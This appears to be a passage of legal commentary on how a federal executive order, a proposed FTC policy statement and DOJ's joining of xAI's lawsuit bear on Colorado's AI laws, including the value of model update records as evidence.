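The December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but it can't repeal them. It also calls for legislation that would override conflicting state laws. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state laws covered here.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responded on 1 July with a proposed policy statement about the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Arnold & Porter report that the agency criticised Colorado's 2024 act for forcing companies to put "ideological bias" into their models. It also suggested that federal law might override the 2026 act, which it said "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC argues that fear of discrimination claims could lead developers to alter accurate outputs, which might be a deceptive practice under section 5 of the FTC Act.

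The theory is weak against the modification triggers themselves. A duty to tell a lender that its loan-scoring tool has changed doesn't require the vendor to alter any score. The 2024 definition was more vulnerable to it because that definition was based on discrimination risk, which the 2026 definitions don't use. The proposal also isn't law, and even a final policy statement wouldn't bind a court deciding whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

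Update records could help a developer if the FTC pursued its theory. Arnold & Porter advises developers to be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for disclosed, legitimate reasons. A changelog and a prompt notice to deployers would be good evidence, so complying with Colorado's notice duty could also reduce a company's federal risk.

The lawsuits may matter more than the policy statement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the government's intervention could encourage private challenges to other states' AI laws. But the government had an automatic right to join xAI's case only because xAI made an equal protection claim. The frontier laws' transparency reports concern catastrophic risk, so a challenge to them wouldn't naturally include such a claim, and the government would need another legal basis to join.
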